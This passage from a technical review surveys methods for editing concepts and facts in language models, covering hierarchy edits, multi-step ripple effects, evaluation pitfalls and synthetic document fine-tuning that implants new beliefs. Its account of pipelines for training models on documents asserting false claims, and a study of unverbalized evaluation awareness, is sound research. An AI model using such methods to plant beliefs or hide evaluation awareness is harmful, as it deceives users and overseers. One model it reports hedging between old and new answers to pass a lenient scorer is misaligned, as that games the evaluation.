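where W† is an approximate inverse of W that keeps only its strongest directions. The result is a direction in the child's activation space that points towards things whose parent is c. To move a child from one parent to another, they change its activation h in every layer:

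h′ = h + β‖h‖(v_new − v_old)

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, and β sets the strength. Suppose activations have two entries, the direction for Israel is (0, 1), the direction for Morocco is (1, 0), and Tiberias has the activation (3, 4), whose length is 5. With β = 0.2, the edit adds 1 × (1, −1) and gives (4, 3). Tiberias used to point more towards Israel and now points more towards Morocco. (The real values of β were around 0.1.)

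Sakata and colleagues tested four models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The hierarchies covered locations, persons, organizations, organisms and research topics. The researchers kept only the relations a model already got right, and tested on branches they hadn't used to fit the maps. For locations, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

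An edit counted as a success if the new parent became more probable than the old one. In Llama 3.1 8B, edits succeeded in 56% of cases on average, compared with 0.1% for random directions of the same length. The criterion is lenient because a third answer could still be more probable than both. In a related test on the same model, the new parent ranked first among all the options only 31% of the time.

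The edit was also less precise than one would want. When Sakata and colleagues applied the same change to things that belonged to neither parent, 21% of previously correct answers became wrong.

### Editing the parent and asking about the ancestors

Sakata and colleagues next edited only the direct parent and asked separately about the ancestors one, two and three steps up. Eight solved examples in the prompt showed the model which level to give, for instance by pairing cities with continents.

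One edit replaced Israel with Morocco as the country for Tiberias, using only the directions for those two countries. Afterwards, the model ranked Morocco above Israel as the city's country, Northern Africa above Western Asia as its region, and Africa above Asia as its continent.

Other edits should leave some higher categories unchanged. Moving Tokyo from Japan to China changes its country but not its region or continent. The table gives success rates for 361 places in Llama 3.1 8B.

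| What should change | Country | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country only | 0.42 | 0.85 (should stay) | 0.85 (should stay) |
| Country and region | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.85 (should stay) |
| All three | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

An edit that does nothing would also preserve the ancestors that should stay, so the 0.85 for them isn't impressive by itself. A simpler method, whose direction is the average activation of a parent's children, preserved slightly more (0.86 to 0.87) but changed the country in only 12% to 29% of cases. Linear Hierarchical Encoding has the advantage because it changed more of what should change while preserving almost as much.

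In the last row, the higher ancestors changed more often than the direct parent. The region changed in 56% of cases and the country in 30%, so in at least 26% of cases the model moved a place to a new region while still ranking its old country above the new one. This is surprising because if the model had reasoned step by step, from Morocco to Northern Africa and then to Africa, the region should rarely have changed unless the country had changed first.

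The pattern is clearer in other models and subjects. When all the ancestors should change, Qwen3 14B changed the country in 2% of cases, the region in 45% and the continent in 51%. For organisms, it changed the direct parent in 2% of cases and the category above it in 80%.

A simpler explanation is that the direction for Morocco probably points partly towards Africa in general, since Moroccan cities are also African cities. Subtracting the direction for Israel and adding the one for Morocco would then change the continent directly, without any inference from the country. This also explains why Tokyo stays in Asia when its country is changed to China, since both directions point partly towards Asia and the subtraction cancels that part out. Sakata and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they do caution that their results don't establish step-by-step propagation or the rewriting of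 a complete hierarchy.

An edit that changes the model's answer about the continent but not the country is only a partial success, because the two answers then contradict each other. Separate success rates for each level can hide such contradictions, so it would help to report how often all three answers were right for the same place.

Across all five subject areas, Llama 3.1 8B made 35% of the changes it should have made. In 86% of the failures, its top answer didn't change after the edit. Edits worked slightly more often when the child and its new parent were well known, judging by Wikipedia page views. This seems to conflict with TAXI's finding about rare subjects, but TAXI didn't account for the popularity of the new category, and both effects are weak.

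### When a category is readable but not used

The directions can also be used to read a category without changing anything, by taking a child's activation and picking the parent whose direction matches it best. Models whose categories are easy to read this way are not always easy to edit, and Qwen3 14B is a counterexample. The table compares it with Llama 3.1 8B on the same relations.

| Subject area | Llama: parent read correctly | Llama: answer changed | Qwen: parent read correctly | Qwen: answer changed |
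|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Persons | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Organizations | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Research topics | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.12 |

In Qwen3 14B, the method could read an organism's parent category 80% of the time, but pushing the activation towards a different parent changed the answer only 12% of the time.

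For example, suppose that the first entry of an activation records whether something is a mammal, but the later layers use only the second entry. Someone could read the category perfectly from the first entry, but changing that entry would have no effect on the answer. Such information is decodable but not causally used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this can arise, when earlier processing leaves behind information that nothing later in the model uses.

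The choice of layers to edit can have a similar effect. Sakata and colleagues read the categories at layer 12 in Llama 3.1 8B, but editing only layers 12 to 21 changed just 4% of the answers, while editing layers 1 to 10 changed 40%. By layer 12, the model may already have passed the category on to other tokens, so a change at the original token would come too late, even though the category is still readable there.

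The distinction is older than model editing. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested it in *Amnesic Probing* on BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a property from the activations. They then removed the directions the probes relied on, repeating this until no such classifier could do better than guessing the most common answer. Probes could read two of the properties about equally well, but only one mattered to the model at the point where it was removed. A probe was 85% accurate at telling whether a word began a phrase, yet removing this information slightly improved the model's word predictions. A probe was 90% accurate at reading detailed parts of speech, and removing those cut correct word predictions from 94% to 12%. Removing the same number of random directions cut them only to 56%.

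Later work has found similar gaps. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, compared 32 models and found that how easily sentence structure could be read from a model's activations didn't predict how well the model could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found that only about 12% of the features most closely aligned with a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B were also among those that most affected the model's true-or-false answers. Removing the features in both groups flipped up to 27% of the answers, while removing those only in the probe-aligned group flipped about 6%.

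The model may still use the information even when an intervention fails, though. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may store the same thing in more than one place and use whichever copy remains, so Qwen3 14B could hold an organism's category in directions that the method missed. The main tests also used multiple-choice questions. When Sakata and colleagues instead used plain sentences such as "Lionel Messi is a soccer player" as examples, the success rate for persons in Qwen3 8B rose from 51% to 77%. The weak effect in Qwen3 14B may therefore come partly from the method and the prompt.

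Sakata and colleagues also found this gap when they fitted a map on one subject area, such as persons, and used it on another, such as organisms. The map could often still identify the right parent, but its directions changed far fewer answers, and almost none for some pairs of areas. Someone editing the model would therefore need separate directions for each area and would have to test them by asking the model questions, because being able to read the new category from the activations doesn't guarantee that its answers will change.

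## How edits carry into multi-step reasoning

After an edit changes Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford, a model can name Hartford as the capital and still get related questions wrong. In an example from *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), someone asks the edited model for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship, and it answers "Madrid". This question takes two steps, from Picasso to Spain and from Spain to its capital, and the edit fails at the second.

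Researchers have studied this problem almost entirely with fact edits. It matters for concept edits too, because people rarely ask for a definition. They ask about particular things, and the model has to connect the thing with the concept before the new definition can affect its answer.

### Two benchmarks for the consequences of an edit

Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests facts within two steps of an edit. The table illustrates its six criteria with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

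| Criterion | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Facts that follow by a rule | Carminowe's siblings now include Prince |
| Compositionality I | A further fact about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | A route to the edited fact from another subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records now include Carminowe |
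| Subject aliasing | Other names for the subject | Prince Roger Nelson also has the new sibling |
| Preservation | Other correct answers to the same question | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother is the same |

When Cohen and colleagues ran this test in 2023, weight editors did poorly and in-context editing did best. The models they used are now old, but a rerun with newer ones gave a similar ranking. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) tested each method on the same subjects and scored the text the models wrote. On Qwen2.5-7B, retrieval, which looks up the edited fact and adds it to the prompt, scored 0.44, against 0.17 for AlphaEdit and 0.15 for ROME.

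The other main benchmark, *MQuAKE* (2023), has longer chains. It contains more than 9,000 questions that take two to four steps to answer, each with invented changes to one or more of the facts in its chain. Another 1,800 cases are based on real changes.

Each case in MQuAKE comes with its own edits, which can contradict the stored answer to another case. For example, one case might move Spain's capital to Hartford while the stored answer to another is still Madrid. In the 3,000-case sample that many researchers use, *DeepEdit* (2024) found 998 cases whose answers become wrong in this way, and it offers a replacement set called MQuAKE-2002. The conflicts matter when an editor applies all the edits together, but they shouldn't affect tests that restore the original model after every case.

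### A two-step question, layer by layer

The thing that links two steps is called the bridge. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the bridge and the answer inside six unedited models. They first removed questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, such as those where "The spouse of Imagine is" already produced "Yoko Ono". They then copied an activation from the middle of the computation into a separate prompt, which led the model to describe in words what it represented.

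Llama 3 8B has 32 layers. On questions it answered correctly, the bridge first appeared around layer 9 on average, at the last token of "Imagine". The answer first appeared around layer 14, at the end of the prompt. On questions it got wrong even though it could recall both facts separately, the bridge appeared later, around layer 12. Biran and colleagues suggest that by then the remaining layers may not contain the fact needed for the second step.

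To test this, researchers copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones, giving the model more layers to finish the question. This corrected up to 66% of the failures. However, they counted a failure as corrected if any choice of layers worked, so the figure measures how often the model could have reached the answer, not how often a practical method would get it there.

The same sequence explains why the edit to Spain's capital fails. Suppose that ROME has made the edit in an early layer:

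| Layers | "The capital of Spain is" | "The capital of the country where Picasso holds citizenship is" |
|---|---|---|
| Early | "Spain" triggers the edit, which supplies Hartford | The model identifies the country as Spain |
| Middle | Hartford moves to the last token | Spain moves to the last token |
| Late | The model outputs Hartford | The model looks up Spain's capital and finds Madrid |

The word "Spain" doesn't appear in the second question. By the time the model has identified the country as Spain, the computation has passed the edited layer, and the later layers still contain the old fact.

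If this account is right, an early-layer edit should work better when the edited fact comes first in the chain. Zhang and colleagues tested this on GPT-J with PMET, an editor in the same family as ROME and MEMIT. Accuracy was 64.29% when the edited fact was the first step and 2.93% when it was the second. The unedited model scored 50.62% and 41.72% on the two groups, so the second group wasn't much harder before the edit.

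In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) also varied which layer they edited. They used ROME to edit GPT-J at one of four layers, then asked the model about the edited fact both directly and as part of a two-step question.

| Edited layer | First step edited: direct question | First step edited: two-step question | Second step edited: direct question | Second step edited: two-step question |
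|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |

Edits to the second step worked better in deeper layers, even though the same edits became much less reliable on direct questions. Accuracy on the two-step question was about a twentieth of accuracy on the direct one at layer 5 and more than a third at layer 20. Edits to the first step showed the opposite trend. Both results fit the layer account.

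But timing can't explain every failure, because even the best combination got only 28.3% of two-step questions right. Another cause is that the edited model often stops at the bridge. After an edit that makes the Eiffel Tower the world's tallest building, the model may answer "Eiffel Tower" when asked which country the tallest building is in. When He and colleagues removed the bridge from the possible outputs, the number of correct answers after a layer-5 edit rose from 85 to 121. In the unedited model, removing the bridge raised the number only from 121 to 125. ROME seems to make the new answer so strong that it blocks the next step.

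### Changing the layers that the second step uses

The simplest remedy is to put copies of the edit in several layers. With copies in six layers, He and colleagues raised accuracy on edited second steps from 3.9% to 39.8%. But the share of neighbouring facts that stayed intact fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and the fluency score fell by more than half, which contradicts their conclusion that this maintained the model's language quality.

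Zhang and colleagues designed a more selective method, IFMET. It first edits early layers with an ordinary prompt such as "The capital city of Spain is". It then edits deeper layers with a prompt that doesn't name Spain, such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". On MQuAKE questions where the edited fact came last, accuracy rose from 6.52% with PMET to 33.38% with IFMET.

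Both changes were necessary for the gain. In a smaller test, PMET scored 15.94% and IFMET 28.38%. Editing deeper layers with only the ordinary prompt scored 17.69%, and using the two-step prompt on only early layers scored 15.07%. However, Zhang and colleagues built the two-step prompts from facts in MQuAKE, so the editing prompts probably resembled the test questions more closely than they would in practice. *ACE* (2025) also attributes failures in multi-step reasoning to deeper layers that earlier editing methods leave out, though it works with individual neurons.

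Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, apply LoRA to every layer and leave the choice of layers to training. They train the model on exercises that require it to use the new fact. For instance, if the edit makes someone a citizen of Japan, an exercise describes a book that mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model has to say which page mentions that person's country. Llama 3 8B edited with ROME answered 86.8% of the single steps in MQuAKE correctly but only 17.6% of the full questions. With CaKE, it answered 90.6% of the steps and 57.3% of the full questions correctly.

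*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, November 2026) challenges this apparently large advance. Shi points out that many MQuAKE questions end in the edited fact, so the correct answer is the phrase that fine-tuning has trained the model to say. Of the 300 two-step questions Shi used for Qwen2.5, 241 were of this kind, and plain fine-tuning already got 81% to 89% of such questions right. Shi therefore collected 213 questions in which the edited fact is only an intermediate step, such as who heads the state a person has become a citizen of. On these, plain fine-tuning scored 30% and CaKE between 27% and 34%, depending on the model.

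Fine-tuning therefore fails where PMET does comparatively well, and vice versa. The layer account can also explain this. ROME and PMET change early layers, so their edits are available to the first step but not to the second. Shi finds that fine-tuning mainly affects what the model says near the output, which is too late to supply a bridge. Yao and colleagues report the same pattern for WISE, which edits later layers and does worse when the edited fact comes first.

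Shi also tested the explanation. In fine-tuned models, the activation at the bridge still resembled the old country more than the new one in most cases. Shi replaced only that activation, using the one the original model produces when reading about the new country. Accuracy on Qwen2.5 rose from 21–28% to about 55%, so the model could evidently carry out the second step once it had the right bridge.

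Shi's own method, LEGIBLE, trains the model to produce that bridge by adding a term to ordinary fine-tuning:

L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the edited model's activation at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and e is the original model's activation at the end of "This is about Japan". The term is zero when the two activations match. If e is (3, 4) and h is (3, 1), it is 9/25, or 0.36. A similar term penalizes changes to the activation when the phrase is about someone else.

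LEGIBLE scored between 62% and 71% on the 213 questions. The unedited models had scored 51% to 54% on the same chains with their original facts, so the edited facts were easier to reason from than the original ones. The edits still had considerable side effects. Qwen2.5 kept 66% of its correct answers about other subjects of the edited relation, compared with 42% after plain fine-tuning.

### Training on the model's own answers

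A model can also fail because it has learned the new fact only as a continuation of a particular text. Fine-tuning uses teacher forcing, so it doesn't train the model to continue from its own words. If those words differ from the training text, the model can return to the old fact. *EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second stage of training to address this.

EtCon's first stage fine-tunes a few feed-forward layers on a chain of reasoning that the model wrote itself, with the new fact as the final answer. A limit on each update keeps the model close to its previous state. In the second stage, the model writes eight complete answers to each question, and reinforcement learning favours those that score above the group's average. Accuracy makes up 70% of the score, and the rest rewards a correct format, no extra material, and agreement between the reasoning and the answer.

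Li and colleagues tested 1,000 MQuAKE cases, each with a single edited fact, and made the edits one after another in the same model. They used GPT-4.1 to grade the full text of each answer.

| Method | Direct questions | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, original answers | – | 69.1% | 36.2% | 85.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 19.1% | 2.7% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| MEMIT | 0.4% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
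| AlphaEdit | 20.4% | 13.9% | 11.3% | 9.5% |
| EtCon | 54.1% | 24.2% | 14.6% | 33.3% |

EtCon did much better than the other methods on multi-step questions, but it also answered far more direct questions correctly, so some of its advantage must come from edits that held more often. Both EtCon and the unedited model did best on four-step questions, which were apparently easier despite their length. EtCon kept between 35% and 40% of the unedited model's accuracy at every length, so the number of steps made little difference.

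### Planning the consequences in advance

An editor can include the consequences of a change in the edit itself. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to work out which other facts should change. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, also consider the facts that should stay the same. They first ran five existing editors on RippleEdits with GPT-J. On average, the editors changed 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed, but also broke 64.7% of those that shouldn't have changed.

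Their method, JNO, plans new values for the edited fact and its neighbours together. Using the keys k and values v from the account of ROME, it minimizes

Σ −log P(oᵢ* | vᵢ) + α Σ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

The first term makes each value produce its intended answer oᵢ*. The second discourages large changes, especially when dᵢ is high, meaning the fact's key is close to the key of something that should stay the same. The third discourages very different values for facts with similar keys (large sᵢⱼ), because one matrix can't easily map nearly identical keys to very different values. α and β weight the last two terms. JNO then checks whether the planned values would still produce the intended answers, and rejects the edit if too many fail.

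On Llama 3, JNO scored 72.1% on logical generalization, compared with 63.1% for the best alternative, and 72.4% on relation specificity, compared with 58.7%. The improvements of "at least 7.0%" that Huang and colleagues report are relative. In absolute terms, the smallest gain on Llama 3 was 4.8 percentage points, on subject aliasing. JNO rejected 3.7% of the edits, and the scores include these in the total. With the check that rejects edits switched off, JNO still beat the alternatives on logical generalization and relation specificity, though by less.

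Every method in this comparison also received the neighbouring facts as edits. The results therefore show how well an editor can write a group of related facts into a model, but give much less evidence about whether the model would infer those facts from one edit. Editing a concept this way would again require a long list of edits.

### How the scoring can make an edit look better

RippleEdits counts an edit only if the edited model answers a direct question about it correctly, and counts a test question only if the model answered it correctly before the edit. For GPT-J, this left an average of 801 of the 2,000 edits based on recent facts and about a third of the test questions. Cohen and colleagues had a good reason to filter, since a failed edit can't have consequences, but scores based on different sets of edits are hard to compare.

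Suppose editor A succeeds on 20 of 100 edits and passes 60% of the ripple tests for those 20, while editor B succeeds on 90 and passes 50% of the tests for those 90. If each edit has one test, A has the higher filtered score, which counts only successful edits, but it produces 12 correct consequences and B produces 45. A reader therefore needs both the number of successful edits and the ripple test results.

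A different problem arises when a test compares only the probabilities of the old and new answers. Suppose the edited model gives the new answer, "Hartford", a probability of 2%, the old answer, "Madrid", 1%, and "Barcelona" 60%. The edit counts as a success because Hartford is more likely than Madrid, even though the model is much more likely to output Barcelona than either.

AlphaEdit's scores show how much the evaluation can matter. On ZsRE questions with Llama 3, Huang and colleagues report an efficacy of 94.0% after 2,000 edits, using a standard measure. Li and colleagues report 18.7% after 1,000 edits, when the model had to write a complete answer and GPT-4.1 judged it. The two studies also applied the edits differently, so the scoring may not account for the whole gap.

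RippleEdits accepts generated text as correct if the right name appears anywhere in it, so a model could pass by listing both the old and the new answer. Li and colleagues saw a model do this when they removed the reward for avoiding extra material. Asked for the citizenship of the football coach Fernando Santos, the model gave both the United States and Portugal as its final answer.

### Predicting which facts will change

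Some ripple effects may be predictable before anyone makes the edit. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) proposes a measure called GradSim, which compares the gradients of two facts. A fact's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise its probability fastest. If g_A and g_B are the gradients of the log probabilities of facts A and B, a small step of size η along g_A changes the log probability of B by approximately

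η (g_A · g_B)

Suppose the log probabilities of A, B and C have gradients (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). A step of 0.1 along A's gradient raises the log probability of B by 0.08 and leaves that of C unchanged. GradSim is the similarity between two such gradients, which is 0.8 for A and B and zero for A and C. In the paper, GradSim correlates with how well ripple effects occur.

*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues instead that ripple effects come mainly from correlations between the model's internal representations. The two explanations may overlap, because facts with similar representations will often have similar gradients.

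Neither measure indicates whether a fact should change. Moving Spain's capital to Hartford should change the answer to the question about Picasso and leave Portugal's capital alone, but the gradient for Portugal's capital may be the more similar of the two. Huang and colleagues found something like this when they grouped edits by the structure of the surrounding facts. When the facts that should stay were densely packed, editors broke more of them but didn't make many more of the intended changes. This finding is only a correlation, because they didn't alter the structure to test its effect.

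Low gradient overlap could still be a useful warning for a concept edit. If the gradient for a new definition of "publisher" barely overlaps with the gradients for its instances, a small weight edit probably won't carry over to those instances.

### When the model reasons before it answers

Writing out the intermediate steps should help an early-layer edit. Once the model has written "Picasso was a citizen of Spain", the word "Spain" is in the text, and the next step can trigger the edit just as a direct question would. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this on GPT-J, where a prompt that encouraged step-by-step reasoning raised average accuracy on MQuAKE from 11.17% to 17.04% with PMET and from 23.04% to 31.01% with IFMET.

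But with PMET, the model gave the old answer almost as often with written reasoning (29.35% of the time) as without it (29.95%). On questions where the edited fact came last, the old answer became slightly more common with written reasoning. The extra correct answers must therefore have come mostly from questions the model had previously got wrong in some other way.

Whether step-by-step reasoning helps also depends on the editing method. *EngramEdit* (2026) describes a method that stores updates in a memory triggered by short sequences of words. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning improved its accuracy on two-, three- and four-step MQuAKE questions, probably because the written steps contain the sequences that trigger the updates. The same prompt lowered accuracy at every length for three other methods, including a form of fine-tuning. So each written step has to bring up the new fact,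 because if one brings up the old fact instead, the rest of the reasoning will build on it.

Li and colleagues give an example in which the model's reasoning returned to the original fact after an edit. The edit had changed Fernando Santos's citizenship to the United States. The model wrote that he was born in Portugal, had spent much of his career there and had managed its national team, and it concluded that he was Portuguese. It then gave the United States as its final answer, but added a correction saying that he was from Portugal. The example comes from a version of EtCon without the consistency reward. Removing that reward lowered reliability on CounterFact from 67.1% to 51.6%.

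The model's argument was sensible, because the edit had changed his citizenship but not his birthplace or career, which still suggested he was Portuguese. A model that reasons at length can recall more of this unedited evidence. The same could happen to a redefined concept, since what the model has learned about authors, contracts and print runs supports the old meaning of "publisher".

However, reasoning models can learn to state an edit. Li and colleagues applied EtCon to a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The edited model gave the new answer to 88.6% of the edited questions and 53.5% of the rephrased ones. Most of these questions tested single facts, so the result doesn't settle how such a model would handle multi-step questions. Researchers have mainly used synthetic document fine-tuning to study whether a model keeps an edit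 when someone argues against it.

### What a concept edit adds

In the examples about Spain, only one step changes, but a concept edit can change several steps of the same chain at once. Before "publisher" is redefined as "very tall building", a model can reason that Victoria University Press is a publisher and publishers are companies, so the press is a company. After the edit, publishers are buildings and the press is no longer a publisher. The press is still a company, so the final answer should stay the same even though both steps have changed.

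A model that updates only the definition will conclude that Victoria University Press is a very tall building. Better multi-step reasoning could make this mistake more common, because the model would more readily apply the new definition to instances that no longer belong in the category. The editing methods in this section assume that the other steps remain true, which is not the case here.

Category edits are closer to the fact edits that researchers have tested. To infer that a cobra barks after its category changes to dog, a model has to go from cobra to dog and then from dog to barking, so the edited fact is the first step. On TAXI, ROME did much better than fine-tuning at these inferences. The layer account would predict this, since ROME changes early layers and fine-tuning tends not to produce an intermediate answer that the next step can use. However, the TAXI experiments didn't examine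 the layers.

The nearest evidence on chains with several changed steps comes from MQuAKE questions with more than one edited fact. Zhang and colleagues let the models reason step by step and grouped the results by the number of edits:

| Method | One edit | Two edits | Three edits | Four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, original answers | 37.0% | 45.3% | 46.9% | 48.5% |
| ROME | 23.8% | 20.9% | 9.0% | 2.6% |
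| PMET | 22.6% | 16.7% | 11.2% | 7.8% |
| IFMET | 30.3% | 35.2% | 24.3% | 31.7% |

Accuracy with ROME and PMET fell steeply as the number of edits grew, although the same questions were easier for the unedited model. Accuracy with IFMET showed no such decline, which suggests that a model can handle several changed steps if the edits reach the layers that use them.

These were separate facts, each with its own edit. With a redefined concept, the steps depend on the same change and may succeed or fail together, so accuracy might fall less steeply. But a model could also use the new meaning at one step and the old meaning at the next. To detect this, a benchmark would need to include chains that use the edited concept more than once, and to check each step as well as the final answer.

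## Training on documents that assume the change, and how deep the belief goes

A benchmark can check the consequences of an edit only if someone has decided what they are, and for many edits nobody has. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, the year might have a different length, or some other mechanism might keep it the same. It is just as unclear what would happen to a car if "wheel" meant something else. In synthetic document fine-tuning, someone decides what the consequences are, writes them down, and then trains the model on thousands of documents that assume they are true.

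### Why the right consequences are unclear

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that model editing inherits its difficulties from belief revision, the philosophical study of how a rational agent should take in new information. It lists 12 open problems, and several concern what an edit leaves unspecified.

Suppose an edit makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possibility most similar to the actual world, but it is often unclear which one that is. The same problem arises when an edit only negates a fact. For example, an edit under which the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't specify where the prime minister lives instead.

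An answer key is hardest to write for the biggest changes. If the moon were made of cheese, perhaps the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock, but it is hard to imagine a plausible history in which that happened. Hase and colleagues still want editors to be able to make such changes, as a stress test of whether people can change even a model's core beliefs.

The right response also depends on what the model already believes. A green apple gives some support to the claim that all ravens are black, because it leaves one fewer object that could be a raven of another colour. If the apple was the last unseen object in the world, it settles the question, but if billions of objects remain, it hardly matters. Two rational agents can therefore draw different conclusions from the same observation. A surprising answer from an edited model may come from its background beliefs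 rather than a bad edit, and Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had checked for this.

A typical editing dataset also states each new claim without a source or evidence. A person told that the Space Needle was in London would want to know who said so and on what evidence. Developers may want a model to resist some changes, such as false claims from users, but the usual tests don't distinguish these from changes it should accept.

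Definition edits leave just as many questions open. Redefining "publisher" as "very tall building" doesn't settle what English speakers now call a company that prints books, or whether the verb "publish" changes too. ConceptEdit and RelEdit settle a few of these questions by convention and don't test the rest.

### Whether there is a belief to revise

Hase and colleagues also question whether language models have editable beliefs. A model trained on text by many authors may represent only what a particular kind of author would say. An edit could then change one simulated author's answers and leave the others unchanged. Later training for truthfulness pushes a model towards a single consistent view, but nobody knows how far.

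Even a model that has beliefs may be unable to revise them properly after an edit. A few training steps on "Beyoncé's latest album is" teach it to produce a certain title. Its earlier training used a fixed body of text, so it never had to work out what else should change when one fact changes.

A model can express confidence in two ways. It can give the answer "Cowboy Carter" a probability of 80%, or it can write "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it" every time. An edit that raises the probability of the title to 95% may not change how sure the model writes that it is.

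*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) cites the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein, who propose standards for when a model counts as believing something: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Their account of coherence covers a model's beliefs at a single time. They leave stability over time to further work, so the account doesn't cover how beliefs should change after an edit.

### A test against a Bayesian standard

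Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which the consequences of an edit were known. They took entities from Wikidata and generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about them, covering 100,000 true facts. Some properties depended on others, so a person's place of education, for example, made certain occupations more likely. They trained an 83-million-parameter model on these sentences from scratch, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data to serve as the rational agent.

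The Bayesian model works by counting. If n_o is the number of sentences that give object o for subject s and relation r, then

p(o | s, r) = (1 + n_o) / Σ (1 + n_o′)

where the sum runs over all possible objects. For a dependent property such as occupation, the model averages over the places where the person may have studied:

p(occupation | person) = Σ p(occupation | university) × p(university | person)

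Suppose there are only two universities, A and B, and ten sentences say that a certain person attended A. The probability that the person attended A is 11/12. If 10% of A's graduates and 70% of B's are politicians, the probability that this person is a politician is 15%. Now suppose an edit changes the person's university to B and counts as 1,000 new sentences. The probability that the person attended B rises to 1,001/1,012, or about 99%, and the probability that the person is a politician rises to 69%.

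Hase and colleagues edited the language model with a rank-one form of LoRA and compared its answers with those of the Bayesian model. These are the results for edits that should have changed the answer to a dependent question:

| Question | Agreement before the edit | Agreement after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The dependent fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
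| The edited relation, for another subject | 91% | 90% |
| The dependent relation, for another subject | 98% | 98% |

The edits held and did almost no damage elsewhere, but the model didn't infer their consequences. For example, changing where Grace Stone Coates had studied should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but it didn't. The model also failed to accept the edited sentence when "is true" was added at the end.

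The 1% result is not as bad as it looks. The Bayesian formula ignores direct statements in the corpus about a person's occupation, which is reasonable in a world designed so that education determines the chances of each occupation. In the real world, someone who had often read that Coates was a producer would probably still believe it after a correction about her university. The small model could also memorize each person's occupation separately, so it may never have learned the general link between education and occupation.

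*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested models from five families and found that the larger and more capable ones updated their beliefs more consistently with Bayes' theorem when given evidence in the prompt. The tests did not change the models' weights, and an edit to the weights may not draw on the same ability.

### From a description of a world to training documents

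Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, start from a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the new claim is true. In one example, the claim is that financial traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios. The context names the researcher who discovered this in 2018, cites an analysis of 14 million trades, explains the effect with brain scans and mentions a hedge fund that profits from it.

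The universe context is meant to spell out consequences that the edit leaves unspecified. For the inverse cube law, it can state whether the length of the year changes and why. Making these choices explicit lets the documents agree with one another and gives an evaluator something to compare the model's answers with. Someone still has to make the choices, because the context doesn't show which of the possible worlds is right.

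A language model then writes the documents in stages. It lists types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, generates specific ideas for each type, and writes documents from the ideas. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (November 2026) adapts this kind of pipeline. It used 11 key facts, 75 document types for each fact and 40 ideas for each type, for a total of 33,000 ideas, and generated up to ten documents from each idea.

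The stages are meant to make the documents varied. To test the effect of variety, Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed the number of different prompts used to generate them. More variety made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions about the claim, but it greatly improved the model's use of the claim in other contexts. This may help explain why fine-tuning failed on ConceptEdit and TAXI, where models learned to state a new definition or category but did not apply it.

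Next, a language model criticizes and revises each document. Revision helps mainly by removing contradictions with the universe context and stating the claim more directly. Making the documents more realistic matters much less. Whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none made no difference, and a second round of revision brought no benefit.

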